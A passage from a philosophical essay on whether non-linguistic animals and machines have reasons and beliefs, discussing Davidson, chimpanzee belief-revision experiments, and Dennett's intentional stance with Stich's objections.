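The Azande differed from Evans-Pritchard in what they accepted as evidence, but we can still attribute reasons to them. If a man accused his neighbour because of the oracle's verdict, that verdict was his motivating reason. To attribute this reason to him, we have to know what he took the dead fowl to show, but we do not have to agree with him.

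The fowl's death gave the man no normative reason to believe his neighbour guilty, because it did not depend on what the neighbour had done. But he did have a good reason to consult the oracle before making an accusation, since Zande courts treated no other proof as conclusive. That reason existed only because of an institution, so the institution claim explains it without the relativity claim.

It is harder to say whether he was irrational. Everyone he trusted vouched for the oracle, which is some evidence that it worked, but he had probably also seen it fail many times. If rationality means responding well to the evidence one has, a single standard can lead to different verdicts on a Zande farmer and on a chemist who has analysed the poison. Much of the apparent support for the relativity claim comes from differences in evidence like this one.

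The difference could extend to logic. Suppose some people accepted contradictions about witches but never about goats. We could state their rule, including the exception, just as we can define quus without using it ourselves. But it would be less clear what they believed about witches. If a man said that his cousin both was and was not a witch, and only sometimes avoided him, we might attribute two conflicting beliefs to him or decide that he used "witch" in two senses. An interpretivist can say that there is no fact about which interpretation is right, and still attribute ordinary beliefs to him about everything else.

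A standard that differs from ours throughout is harder to attribute than one that differs only in part. If a speaker seems to accept every sentence we would reject and reject every sentence we would accept, the obvious conclusion is that we have confused her signs for "yes" and "no", and once we swap them she agrees with us. If no such correction helps, we lose our reason for thinking that she accepts or rejects anything. Similarly, if the animal alone on its island walks away from water whenever it is dehydrated, we might suppose that it wants to avoid water. But if its behaviour fits no set of wants and beliefs better than any other, attributing them explains nothing. Stephen Stich and other critics think that we can attribute beliefs to agents much less rational than Davidson supposes, so an agent may be able to depart further from our standard than he thought before attribution fails.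 An interpretivist will say that an agent beyond that point has no reasons, whereas on the inner-representation view it might still have some.

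## Dogs and chimpanzees: reasons without language

In the 1970s, the American philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think. A dog chases a cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so it rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. It seems natural to say that the dog is barking there because it believes the cat went up the oak. The belief is false, but it is sensible given what the dog saw, so the principle of charity allows us to attribute it.

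Davidson retells the story in *Rational Animals* (1982) and rejects Malcolm's conclusion. He accepts that dogs do clever things, and that we may have no better way to explain this behavior than by attributing beliefs to them. But he denies that any creature without language has beliefs, desires or intentions. If he is right, the dog has no motivating reason for barking up the oak.

### Davidson's argument

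Davidson first made the argument in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and developed it in *Rational Animals*. It has three premises:

1. A creature can have one belief only if it has many others.
2. A creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. A creature can have the concept of belief only if it communicates with another creature in language.

Premises 2 and 3 together entail that a creature without language has no beliefs. Davidson also thinks, as the blog Notes from the Wired explains, that beliefs, desires and intentions cannot occur separately, so such a creature has no desires or intentions either.

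The first premise makes it hard to say what the dog believes. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree, and could tell us so. The dog's barking fits both descriptions equally well. Davidson also doubts that anything could have a belief about an oak, or even about a tree, without general beliefs about trees. The course notes *Donald Davidson* quote a related point from Wittgenstein, that we can say a dog expects his master to beat him, but not that he expects his master to beat him tomorrow. These considerations suggest that dogs have fewer or vaguer beliefs than we tend to suppose, but they don't show that dogs have none. Davidson relies on the other two premises to argue for that stronger conclusion.

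To support the second premise, Davidson describes a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, finds no coin and is surprised. Davidson thinks that being surprised, as opposed to merely startled, involves noticing that what one believed was false. The man must therefore be able to think of his belief as something that can be true or false, which requires the concept of belief. Davidson holds that having any belief at all requires grasping this contrast between how things are and how one takes them to be.

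The third premise is about where a creature could get the idea of such a contrast. Suppose a dog has learned to come to the kitchen when a bell rings. Its behaviour depends on the bell, but also on the movement of air near its ears and the firing of nerves inside them. If we look only at the dog, it seems arbitrary to say that it is responding to the bell rather than to one of these other causes. Now suppose a second creature also responds to the bell, and each notices the other's response. The two creatures and the bell form a triangle. Each creature has its own nerves, but the bell is a cause of both responses, so we have grounds for saying that both are responding to the bell. The second creature also allows for error, because the two responses can differ when one is mistaken.

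Davidson calls this triangulation. He does not think it is enough for thought, since two dogs watching one cat also form a triangle. The creatures must also be able to tell each other how things are, because only then can they have the idea of a world that is a certain way whatever either of them thinks. This makes Davidson's view a weak form of the membership claim. A thinker needs somebody to talk to, but the two need not share a language or a set of norms, and nobody has to keep score of commitments as in Brandom's account.

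*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* traces the conclusion to the constraints that Davidson places on a radical interpreter. That seems to be a weak point in the argument, because even if an interpreter needs a triangle to discover what a creature is thinking about, it doesn't follow that the creature needs one to think about it. Davidson can close this gap with his interpretivism, but people who regard beliefs as inner representations will say that the dog's inner state could represent the bell even if no second creature had ever existed.

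### What the critics reject

Most critics concentrate on the second premise. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock accepts that beliefs need connections with other beliefs, but thinks a small network is enough for simple thoughts. He sees no reason why a creature should need the concept of belief to have beliefs. A dog that stops barking up the oak when it hears the cat in the maple has corrected a mistake, and it can do this by attending to the cat, without thinking about its own mind.

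Glock also argues that animals can act for reasons. He thinks reasons are normally facts about the world, not states of mind, so an animal needs only to be aware of a fact and act in light of it, without thinking about its own beliefs. The oak case is awkward for him because it is not a fact that the cat went up the oak. But the dog saw the cat running towards the oak, and Glock could say that this fact was its reason.

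Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on believers*, takes Davidson's thesis to be that animal and human cognition differ in kind, since he does not deny animals all cognitive capacities. Her reply depends on what it takes to have the concept of belief. On a demanding reading, a creature has to represent beliefs as beliefs. On a weaker reading, it only has to grasp that things can differ from how they seem, and triangulation seems to require no more than this. The weaker reading makes the second premise more plausible, but it also makes the requirement easier for an animal without language to meet.

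Susan Hurley held that a reason can be an animal's own even if the animal has not conceptualised it, and she rejected a strong version of the first premise. She accepted that an agent with reasons must have some connected abilities and be able to make mistakes, but thought these abilities might work only in certain contexts, which she called islands of practical rationality. One example is a monkey that sees that A outranks B and B outranks C and can infer that A outranks C, but cannot make the same kind of inference about anything except rank. Hurley would say that this monkey has a reason to defer to A, but would not conclude that it can reason in general.

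Hurley also discussed Sheba, a chimpanzee in an experiment on self-control. Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, and the experimenter always gave that dish to another chimpanzee and the other dish to Sheba. She would have got more by pointing at the smaller amount, but she kept pointing at the larger. When the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals that Sheba had learned, she began to choose the smaller number. She seems to have had a reason to point at the smaller quantity that she could act on only when symbols replaced the food.

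The blog post *McDowell on rational animals* (2010) goes further and says that the monkey's inference gives it a reason that justifies its conclusion, even if the monkey lacks the concepts to recognise the principle it follows. On Davidson's view this cannot be right, because the monkey has no conclusion to justify. Examples like these cannot easily settle the matter, since Davidson could redescribe each as skilful behaviour without belief. Experiments on how animals respond to evidence are more useful, because they reveal more of the structure that beliefs are supposed to have.

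### Two boxes

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. In the first experiment, a researcher hid food in one of two boxes and gave the chimpanzee a clue about one of them. The chimpanzee chose a box. The researcher then gave a clue about the other box and let the chimpanzee choose again.

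The experimenter gave a weak clue by shaking the box so that something rattled inside, and a strong clue by turning the box round so that the chimpanzee could see the food through a glass pane. The order of the clues varied between trials. In some other trials, the chimpanzee got only one clue and one choice, then received the contents of the box it had chosen. According to a caption reproduced in Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025), this meant that the chimpanzees could not predict whether their first choice would count, so they had an incentive to take it seriously.

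The chimpanzees tended to switch when the weak clue came first and to keep their choice when the strong clue came first. The abstract for a 2026 conference talk, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, reports that the order of the clues clearly affected how often the fifteen chimpanzees switched (χ² = 14.03, df = 1, p < .001).

A second experiment, also with fifteen chimpanzees, used a rattle as the strong clue and a trail of food leading to the other box as the weak one. The difference was again clear (χ² = 20.52, df = 1, p < .001). The chimpanzees favored the sight of food over the rattle in the first experiment and the rattle over the trail in the second, so they were not treating rattles as weak evidence in general. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds* reports that they made rational choices two or three times as often as other choices across the tasks. That would be between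 two thirds and three quarters of the time, well above chance but less than the "almost always" in some press reports.

*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025) compares a model of rational choice with several alternatives. In the rational model, the first choice depends on the strength of the first clue, and the second depends on the sum of both clues' strengths. Evidence for the left box counts as positive and evidence for the right box as negative. For example, if a rattle on the left is worth +1 and the sight of food on the right is worth −3, the sum is −2 in either order, so the chimpanzee should end up choosing the right box. The paper's data files describe the other models, which predict different patterns of switching in the first two experiments.

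| Model | What the second choice depends on | Weak clue first | Strong clue first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational choice | Both clues | Switch | Stay |
| Cue saliency | Only the stronger clue | Switch | Stay |
| Belief perseveration | Only the first clue | Stay | Stay |
| Recency bias | Only the second clue | Switch | Switch |
| Null | Neither clue | Random | Random |

The models predict only what a chimpanzee will usually do, since each allows for some noise. The results count against perseveration, recency bias and random choice. But a chimpanzee that noticed only the most striking clue would behave much as the rational model predicts, so the researchers needed further tests. Jan Engelmann, a co-author of the study, expects that many other animals would pass the first two experiments, according to the news article *The evolution of rationality*.

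The third experiment used three boxes. The chimpanzee received strong evidence for one, weak evidence for another and none for the third. The experimenter then removed the box with the strong evidence and let the chimpanzee choose between the other two. If it had attended only to the strongest clue, it would have had no basis for choosing between them. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* reports that the chimpanzees still mostly chose the box with the weak evidence. In another version, the experimenter removed whichever box the chimpanzee chose first, and the researchers checked whether it then chose the next best one.

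The fourth experiment tested whether chimpanzees distinguish new evidence from repeated evidence. Each chimpanzee heard food in one box, saw food in the other and made a choice. In one condition, the first sound came from shaking the box, and the experimenter shook it again after the choice. In the other, the first sound was food dropping into the box, and more food dropped in after the choice. Only the second drop gave the chimpanzees new, independent evidence. They were significantly more likely to switch after the second drop than after the second shake. This fits the rational model, but the second drop might also have suggested that the box now held two pieces of food. A chimpanzee could then prefer that box because it wanted more food, without being any more confident that the box held food at all. 404 Media reports that each of the five experiments included between 15 and 23 chimpanzees.

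### When the rattle was only a stone

The fifth experiment surprised the researchers most. Twenty-two chimpanzees received weak evidence for one box, then stronger evidence for the other, and chose the second. The experimenter then revealed something about the stronger evidence.

In the visual version, the chimpanzee had seen what looked like food through a blurry pane. The experimenter then showed it that the pane either had a picture of an apple stuck to it or was clear. In the auditory version, the chimpanzee had heard a rattle, and the experimenter took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. The chimpanzees switched more often after the picture or the stone than after the clear pane or the leaf (χ² = 16.27, df = 1, p < .001), and the effect did not differ detectably between the two versions (χ² = 0.11, p = .743).

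Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, call the picture and the stone defeaters. An overriding defeater is evidence that a belief is false. Seeing an empty table overrides my belief that my phone is on it. An undermining defeater takes away my reason for a belief without giving me a reason to think it false. If I learn that the friend who told me my phone was on the table is often wrong, I should be less confident that it is there, although it may well be.

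Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, argued that undermining defeaters would be a good test of animal rationality. They distinguish unreflective from reflective responses to evidence. A gazelle that decides a waterhole is safe and then runs when it hears a rustle responds unreflectively, because it thinks about predators and not about its evidence. To respond reflectively, an animal must identify something as evidence and assess it. Melis and Monsó hold that responding to an undermining defeater must be reflective, since the thought that a source is unreliable is a thought about evidence. They deny that this thought requires language.

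No published study had tested this directly when they wrote, so they relied on experiments with other aims. In one, researchers repeatedly played vervet monkeys a recording of one individual's "wrr" call, which signals that another group is near, when no other group was there. The monkeys began to ignore that individual's wrr calls. They also soon paid less attention when it made a different call with a similar meaning, which suggests they had come to regard the caller as unreliable. In another, dogs followed a person's pointing to find food until that person misled them. They then tended to ignore that person but followed a new one.

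Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, object that there are simpler explanations. The dogs had repeatedly followed the person's finger to an empty container, so they may have stopped associating that person's pointing with food, or come to associate the person with disappointment. They had no such history with the new person. More generally, if an animal learns that a source is unreliable through its own experiences of being wrong, those experiences might explain its behaviour without any thought about reliability.

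Niederl and Virányi say that much the same complaint arguably applies to Schleihauf and colleagues, because the new information overrides the chimpanzees' earlier evidence and makes it irrelevant. The complaint describes the first two experiments well, but Schleihauf and colleagues did not present those as tests of undermining. It may also fit the stone case, if the chimpanzee concluded that the box had contained a stone instead of food. It fits the picture case less well, because someone who finds that the apple was a picture on the glass has lost a reason for thinking there was food in the box, but has not learned that the box is empty.

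The more serious doubt is whether a chimpanzee has to think about evidence to respond correctly to the picture. It could think, "That was a picture, and there are crumbs by the other box." This thought about pictures and crumbs replaces the earlier thought that there was an apple behind the glass, and it leads to the same choice as a thought about misleading evidence would. The researchers took some precautions against the cruder explanation that chimpanzees avoid boxes with stones and pictures. They ran additional trials in which the chimpanzees saw only the defeater, with no earlier evidence to defeat, and they tested a model in which the defeater alone determined the choice. But even if chimpanzees have no such aversion, they might be keeping track of apples and stones rather than reasons.

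Engelmann disagrees. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, he says the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, an outside expert on animal cognition, agrees about reflection but leaves open what form it takes, since chimpanzees might be thinking mainly in pictures. The published abstract is worded more confidently, concluding that chimpanzees "metacognitively evaluate conflicting pieces of evidence".

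Niederl and Virányi suggest a different test. An animal learns separately that two tunnels lead to food, that one tunnel is transparent and the other opaque, and that a certain experimenter competes for food. In the crucial trial, the competitor watches for the first time as the animal chooses a tunnel. A tunnel's opacity is normally no reason to use it, but it becomes one when a competitor is watching. An animal that chose the opaque tunnel on its first try could not have learned to do so by losing food in the transparent one. They are developing this design for dogs.

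### Later experiments

The 2026 conference abstract reports a new experiment in which 22 chimpanzees chose a box, sometimes with evidence and sometimes without. A competitor then made the opposite choice, and the chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, even when it could not see what that evidence was. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did (z = 2.02, p = .043). This result is much less decisive than those of the earlier experiments. If it holds up, it matters for the dispute about reflection, because the chimpanzees had to treat the competitor's view into the box as relevant to where the food was, rather than respond to something they had learned directly about the food.

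Others' opinions may still matter less to apes than to us. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (O'Madagain et al., 2022) found that both apes and young children looked for more information when new evidence contradicted equally strong old evidence. But the apes were more sensitive to conflicting physical evidence, while the children were more sensitive to disagreement from a peer.

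Some experiments find little evidence of sophisticated inference. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring* describes a task in which apes had to use the movement of a partly hidden breadstick's ends to work out whether it was intact or broken. In the first experiment, only one of the 12 subjects showed any sign of doing this, and it might have been using a simpler strategy. A few more passed after small changes to the procedure. They may have learned a trick, or they may have first needed some experience of how breadsticks behave. This is what one would expect if Hurley is right that apes reason well in some contexts and poorly in others.

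### Which premises the results affect

The experiments support Davidson's first premise more than they threaten it. To explain why a stone affects the chimpanzee's choice after a rattle but a leaf does not, we have to suppose that the chimpanzee connects what it heard with what could have made the noise, and connects that with where the food is. This is a small network of beliefs, if it is one at all. The results suggest that such a network can exist without words. But they leave unclear exactly what the chimpanzee believes, since it would make the same choices whether it was thinking of an apple, fruit or just something to eat.

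How they bear on the second premise depends on how much the concept of belief requires. On Roskies's deflationary reading, it requires only grasping that things may not be as one takes them to be, and there is some evidence that chimpanzees grasp this. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose between two cups and then offered to exchange the chosen cup for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees accepted more often when they had not seen where the food went. In an earlier study that Melis and Monsó discuss, chimpanzees chose between a large grape that a lens made look small and a small grape that a lens made look large. All of them learned to choose the grape that looked smaller. Melis and Monsó take this to show that chimpanzees understand the difference between being large and seeming large.

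Niederl and Virányi reply that the chimpanzees may have learned to avoid the larger-looking grape when it was in the box. But chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn to pick the smaller of two rewards to get the larger, and Sheba's difficulty with the sweets also suggests that this is hard to learn. Anyone who defends this explanation would have to say why the chimpanzees learned so much faster here. Similarly, a chimpanzee that takes the safe reward may feel unsure without thinking that one of its beliefs could be false. On the demanding reading of the second premise, none of these results shows that chimpanzees have the concept of belief.

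If chimpanzees evaluate their own beliefs, then they meet the second premise, and the third premise is false unless they also communicate in the required way. If they don't, a defender of Davidson can say that they have no beliefs and that "belief revision" is a convenient description of complicated behaviour. Melis and Monsó note that comparative psychologists assume that animals have beliefs and design experiments on that basis, rather than testing whether they do. The success of these experiments gives the assumption some support, but someone who thinks "belief" should have a more demanding meaning can still reject it.

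The results barely bear on the third premise. The chimpanzees at Ngamba Island live with other chimpanzees and with people, and they watch one another closely, so they have triangulated. Even if they all had beliefs, a solitary creature might still have none. To test that, we would need an animal that had been alone since birth, and an experiment could show only how it behaved. Davidson and his critics disagree about whether such behaviour would express beliefs.

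Still, the experiments make Davidson's position harder to defend. We can fairly easily deny that the dog at the oak has beliefs, because a habit of running to where cats were last heading would explain its behavior. A chimpanzee that ranks three kinds of evidence, discounts a repetition and changes its mind when a rattle turns out to come from a stone behaves in many of the ways that led us to attribute beliefs to one another. Someone who denies that it has beliefs has to explain this pattern another way, and then say why the same explanation would not be enough for a human who did the same things silently.

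### Is weighing evidence acting for a reason?

Weighing evidence is not sufficient for having reasons. The human visual system estimates distance by combining several cues and giving more weight to the more reliable ones, but nobody has a reason for seeing a chair as two metres away. Behaving efficiently is not sufficient either. Starlings walk to food that is very close and fly to food further away, which maximises the energy they gain, but Melis and Monsó point out that by this standard a digestive system could also count as rational.

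They think the deciding question is whether we have to mention the whole animal's perceptions, beliefs and desires to explain what it does. When someone catches a ball, her beliefs about the ball and her desire to catch it explain the catch, but they do not explain each adjustment of her muscles. The chimpanzees' choices seem more like the catch. A sound, a glimpse and the later discovery of a stone all affect one choice because the chimpanzee wants the food. If it had wanted to avoid apples, the same evidence would presumably have led it to choose the other box.

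The rattle is primarily a reason to believe that there is food in the left box, and the food is a reason to choose that box. On Glock's view, a chimpanzee that correctly works out that there is food in the left box, and chooses the box because of the food, acts for that reason, even if it has no thoughts about reasons. By this standard, the first two experiments are enough to show an animal acting for a reason, and Malcolm's story may be too.

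Niederl and Virányi set a higher standard for responding to a reason as a reason. The agent has to recognise that a fact favours doing something, and do it because of this. The agent does not need the word "favours" or an explicit thought about favouring, which few human adults have when they act. It is enough if facts attract the agent to the actions they favour, and this reflects the agent's competence. That is close to Butterfill's idea that an agent acts for a reason when it acts partly because it takes the action to be reasonable. Only the fifth experiment and the one with the competitor come near to testing whether chimpanzees meet this standard, and a first-order explanation is still possible for both. So there is good evidence that chimpanzees act for reasons in Glock's sense, and suggestive evidence that they do so in the stronger sense.

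Schleihauf thinks humans differ from chimpanzees in discussing their reasons. "We give and ask for reasons," she told Scientific American, in words that could be Brandom's. But she means that discussion improves a capacity apes already have, whereas Brandom thinks there are no beliefs to improve until the discussion begins. A follower of Brandom could say that the chimpanzees are very good at sorting boxes, just as Brandom's parrot is good at sorting colours. The comparison is strained, though, because the chimpanzees respond to what supports and what undermines the idea that there is food in a box, and Brandom had criticised the parrot for responding to nothing of that kind. On his account, the chimpanzees still aren't answerable to anyone for getting it right.

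### Do chimpanzees have norms of their own?

Chimpanzees might not entirely lack social standards. In ČT24's *Nové poznatky o lidoopech narušují představu o výjimečnosti lidské mysli*, a Czech report on recent research, the philosopher Kristin Andrews points out that chimpanzee communities have different customs. In one community, biting a leaf is an invitation to play, and in another it shows an interest in mating. Some groups crack nuts with wooden hammers and others with stones. A chimpanzee that moves to a new group has to learn its ways, somewhat as people do abroad.

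A custom need not be a norm. Everyone in a group might use stone hammers because they saw their mothers use them, without regarding wooden hammers as wrong. *In Search of Animal Normativity* (Andrews et al., 2024) proposes looking for patterns of conformity that a community socially maintains, for example by punishing individuals who depart from them or rewarding those who conform. Researchers can apply this definition without first deciding what the animals think about their own behaviour. For the same reason, finding such a pattern would not show that chimpanzees have the concept of a duty, a concept Searle doubted they have. Researchers would also face Brandom's problem of telling punishment from mere hostility.

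The leaf-biting case is more interesting than the hammers because the gesture's meaning depends on the community. A newcomer that bites a leaf to start a game may get a different response from the one it wanted, which gives it a reason to change its signals. That reason exists only because of how the others behave, like the reason to drive on the left in Britain. Whether it supports the institution claim for chimpanzees depends on whether the others merely respond to the gesture in a certain way or also treat some uses of it as mistakes.

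Cooperation also seems to affect how chimpanzees deal with uncertainty. *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities* (Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) reports that chimpanzees prepare for two outcomes that cannot both happen, and do so more in a collective context. But as with Wason's card puzzle, a social setting can strengthen a capacity that does not depend on it.

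If chimpanzees have norms, a defender of the membership claim could accept that they have reasons because they belong to communities of their own. But those norms would be about how to signal, share or fight, and Brandom's account requires norms about what counts as evidence for what. No one has found a chimpanzee that objects when another ignores the evidence of a rattle. And the chimpanzee in front of the two boxes gets its food by being right about where the food is, whether or not other chimpanzees would have approved.

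## A chess computer: reasons attributed because they predict

The experiments with chimpanzees leave it uncertain whether "belief" is the right word for what guides the animals' choices. Daniel Dennett thought the choice of word matters little. On his view, a thing has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent that has them. He called this approach the intentional stance and introduced it with the example of a chess computer.

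### Three ways to predict a move

Suppose you are playing against such a computer. Your king is on your back row behind three unmoved pawns, and you have just moved your rook off that row to take a pawn. The computer could now move its rook down an open column to your back row. That would be checkmate, since your king cannot escape and none of your pieces can block or capture the rook. The computer could instead use the rook to take an unprotected bishop.

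Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three stances for predicting a chess computer's move. In the physical stance, you apply the laws of nature to the machine's physical state and follow the currents through its circuits. This would work in principle, but nobody could do the calculation. The physical stance is mostly useful for breakdowns, as when you predict that the computer will do nothing because someone has unplugged it. In the design stance, you follow the instructions in the program. If the program scores every position and picks the move that leads to the highest score, you can predict the move by working out the scores yourself, as long as the machine is working properly. But Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way.

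In the intentional stance, you ask what the best move would be. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, quotes Dennett's later summary of the method, which has four steps:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. The computer ought to know the rules and where the pieces are.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have. The computer ought to want checkmate most of all, and to want to capture pieces and protect its own because this usually helps.
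4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires if its beliefs are true. The computer will move its rook to your back row.

If the computer takes the bishop instead, you might infer that it overvalues capturing pieces or that it never considered the other move. Even when the stance works well, it rarely singles out one move. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimates that it usually rules out about ninety percent of the legal moves, which would leave three out of thirty. It is still the best method available to an opponent who can't use the other two stances.

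In 1971 Dennett said that doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs are misplaced, because we make the same calculation whether we call its states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". He added that the method works whatever the machine is made of, and whether or not it is conscious or belongs to the community of moral agents. He therefore rejects both the membership claim and Searle's distinction between intrinsic and observer-relative intentionality. On his view, the computer's motivating reason for moving its rook can be that the move is checkmate.

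### Thermostats and Martians

If prediction is all that matters, a thermostat seems to have beliefs too. We can say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes that the room is colder, and turns on the heating for that reason. The prediction is correct, but anyone who knows that a switch closes below 20 degrees can make it without mentioning beliefs, so the thermostat qualifies only trivially. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* would exclude it altogether with a "unity condition", which allows us to use intentional concepts only when they unify otherwise disparate episodes. Everything a thermostat does is already the same kind of event. A chess computer may sacrifice its queen in one game and shuffle its king back and forth in another, and these moves have little in common except that each helps it to avoid losing.

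In *True Believers*, Dennett treats the difference as one of degree. If we connected the thermostat to a float in a water tank, the same device would "believe" that the tank was low, so its workings don't determine what its beliefs are about. The more ways a system has of sensing and acting, the harder it is to connect it to something else without rebuilding it.

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested an objection involving hypothetical Martians who can predict everything we do by physics alone. They would never need the intentional stance, so perhaps we attribute beliefs to one another only because we can't make such predictions ourselves.

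In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett answers with a prediction contest between an Earthling and the Martian. The Earthling overhears a telephone call in which someone says he is on his way home and agrees to pick up a bottle of wine. She predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and someone will get out holding a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by tracing every particle. Her success would look like magic to the Martian, because the car could take any of countless routes and she has calculated none of them. Dennett concludes that she has noticed a pattern the Martian has missed.

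In *Real Patterns*, Dennett uses a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, to explain what makes a pattern real. In each row, runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, which makes five black bars across the picture, but the printer gets some of the dots wrong. Listing every dot always takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions is much shorter. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the exceptions take about 90 bits and the bars need few more. If half the dots are wrong at random, mentioning the bars saves nothing. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can think of that description.

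The Martian has the equivalent of the full list. "He wants to get home with some wine" is a far shorter description, and it remains accurate if he takes a different road. Dennett compares beliefs with centres of gravity, which appear in true and useful statements about an object even though they are not parts of it. He calls this view mild realism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, by contrast, thought that any pattern of belief must ultimately be a pattern of structures in the brain.

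Dennett's argument is a good answer to the objection that beliefs exist only in the observer's interpretation, since observers don't decide which descriptions are short. But compressible behaviour is not enough for having beliefs, because the movement of the tides is compressible too. The argument also leaves open what to say when two very different attributions describe the same behaviour equally well.

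### Where the standard comes from

You could work out the computer's best move because chess has clear rules and a clear goal. For most agents, an observer has to get a standard of rationality from somewhere else, and Dennett suggested more than one source.

In 1971 Dennett often appealed to evolution. He imagined landing on a planet whose inhabitants are as unlike us as possible. If natural selection has shaped them, they should respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. We can find out what they need and what threatens them, work out what they ought to want and notice, and predict what they will do. He admitted that this is anthropomorphism of a sort, but thought it innocent, because we assume only that they perceive, act and are rational, and need not assume that they share any of our tastes or feelings.

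Stich (2011) attacks this appeal to evolution in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay first published in 1981. He argues that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to believe that all similar food is poisonous, even if most of it is safe. An invalid way of reasoning can also give the right answer in an animal's usual surroundings. If Dennett defined a rational belief as whatever belief natural selection favours, logic and decision theory would no longer tell us what an animal ought to believe. We would have to study its physiology and history in detail, which the intentional stance was meant to let us avoid.

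A second possible source is an ideal theory of rationality that extends logic, decision theory and game theory. Stich doubts that anyone knows what such a theory would be about. For example, should a frog believe that there is an insect to its right, or only that there is food there? Should Descartes have believed his own theory of vortices? In a passage that Datteri quotes, Dennett writes, "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say." But he did deny that it consists in logical consistency or in believing everything that follows from one's beliefs.

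Stich prefers a third source, our own practice. On his account, when we say that someone believes it is raining, we are saying that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say sincerely that it is raining. The similarity depends partly on what she would infer. Stich writes that we measure others "not against an idealized standard but against ourselves". If he is right, we should find it easy to attribute beliefs to people whose mistakes we might make ourselves, and hard when we can't imagine making their mistakes.

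*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) argues that in artificial intelligence, too, the norm of rationality depends on a description of human beings. Researchers usually define a rational machine as one that maximises expected utility, but the paper holds that they also want machines to reason as people do. The paper acknowledges that this fits some research better than the rest. A chess computer that wins by methods no human would use is still playing rationally, given its goal.

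Our own practice brings society into the account only through the interpreter, as in Kripke's reply about Crusoe. Still, two interpreters from different societies might disagree about whether the computer is enough like them. Stich also thinks beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour, so an agent could have many such states even if nobody could put their content into words.

### The boy at the lemonade stand

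Stich's best-known objection is that people are often irrational. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change, he doesn't conclude that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that the boy is cheating him out of two cents. He concludes that the boy is bad at sums. An astronaut may see an asteroid through the window and forget to allow for its gravity when setting the controls. Someone with a dreadful allergy to chocolate may want a chocolate bar so much that he eats it. Stich argues that if beliefs and desires are those that an ideally rational agent would have, we can't describe any of these people. Research on how people get Wason's card problem wrong would make no sense either. (Stich (1985) separately rejects philosophical arguments that no experiment could show people to be irrational.)

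Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings, a hard line and a soft line. On the hard line, we assume perfect rationality and explain failures by changing the beliefs or desires we attribute. If this keeps failing, we give up the intentional stance for the design stance. Dennett thinks a hospital attendant makes this switch with a patient who compulsively does the opposite of what people suggest. When someone sincerely asserts a contradiction, the hard line implies that no coherent account of his beliefs is possible. Stich answers that there is nothing incoherent about a man who has miscalculated his bank balance.

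On the soft line, we start with the ideal and make allowances. Dennett had already suggested in 1971 that if a creature followed a rule of logic only on certain subjects, we could give it a separate rule for each. He later agreed that people learn a great deal about one another's weaknesses from experience, but insisted that they add this knowledge to a basic assumption of rationality. He was uneasy about specifying how much error to allow, which he compared to adding a rule to chess that allows up to a certain number of illegal moves per game.

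The soft line seems right about chess. If you have noticed that the computer is greedy, you will predict that it will take the bishop, and you can still say it is trying to win. Accepting the soft line means granting much of Stich's objection, because knowing how children add is what helps you predict the boy's mistake. But to see it as a mistake in a sum, you have to suppose that he is trying to give you the right change and that most of what he does makes sense given that aim.

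### One choice, three agents

Another problem is that different combinations of beliefs and desires can fit the same behaviour, even if the agent never makes a mistake. Suppose an agent chooses a guaranteed 40 points over a gamble that yields either 100 points or nothing. The table lists three explanations for this choice.

| Chance of winning, according to the agent | What it wants | How it chooses | Value of the sure 40 | Value of the gamble |
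|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Points, each worth the same | Picks the best | 40 | 30 |
| 0.6 | Points, with a total worth its square root | Picks the best | 6.32 | 6 |
| 0.3 | As few points as possible | Picks the worst | −40 | −30 |

The first agent thinks the gamble is unlikely to succeed. The second thinks it will probably succeed but cares less about each extra point than about the one before, so it values the gamble at 0.6 × √100, or 6, and the certain 40 points at √40, or about 6.32. The third agent hates points and always picks the option it considers worst. It considers the 40 points worse than the gamble, so it takes them.

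More choices can separate the first two agents. If we offer each of them a sure 33 points instead of 40, the first takes them, because 33 is more than 30. The second gambles, because √33 is only about 5.74. But the third agent always chooses as the first does, because it ranks the options in the reverse order and picks the one it likes least.

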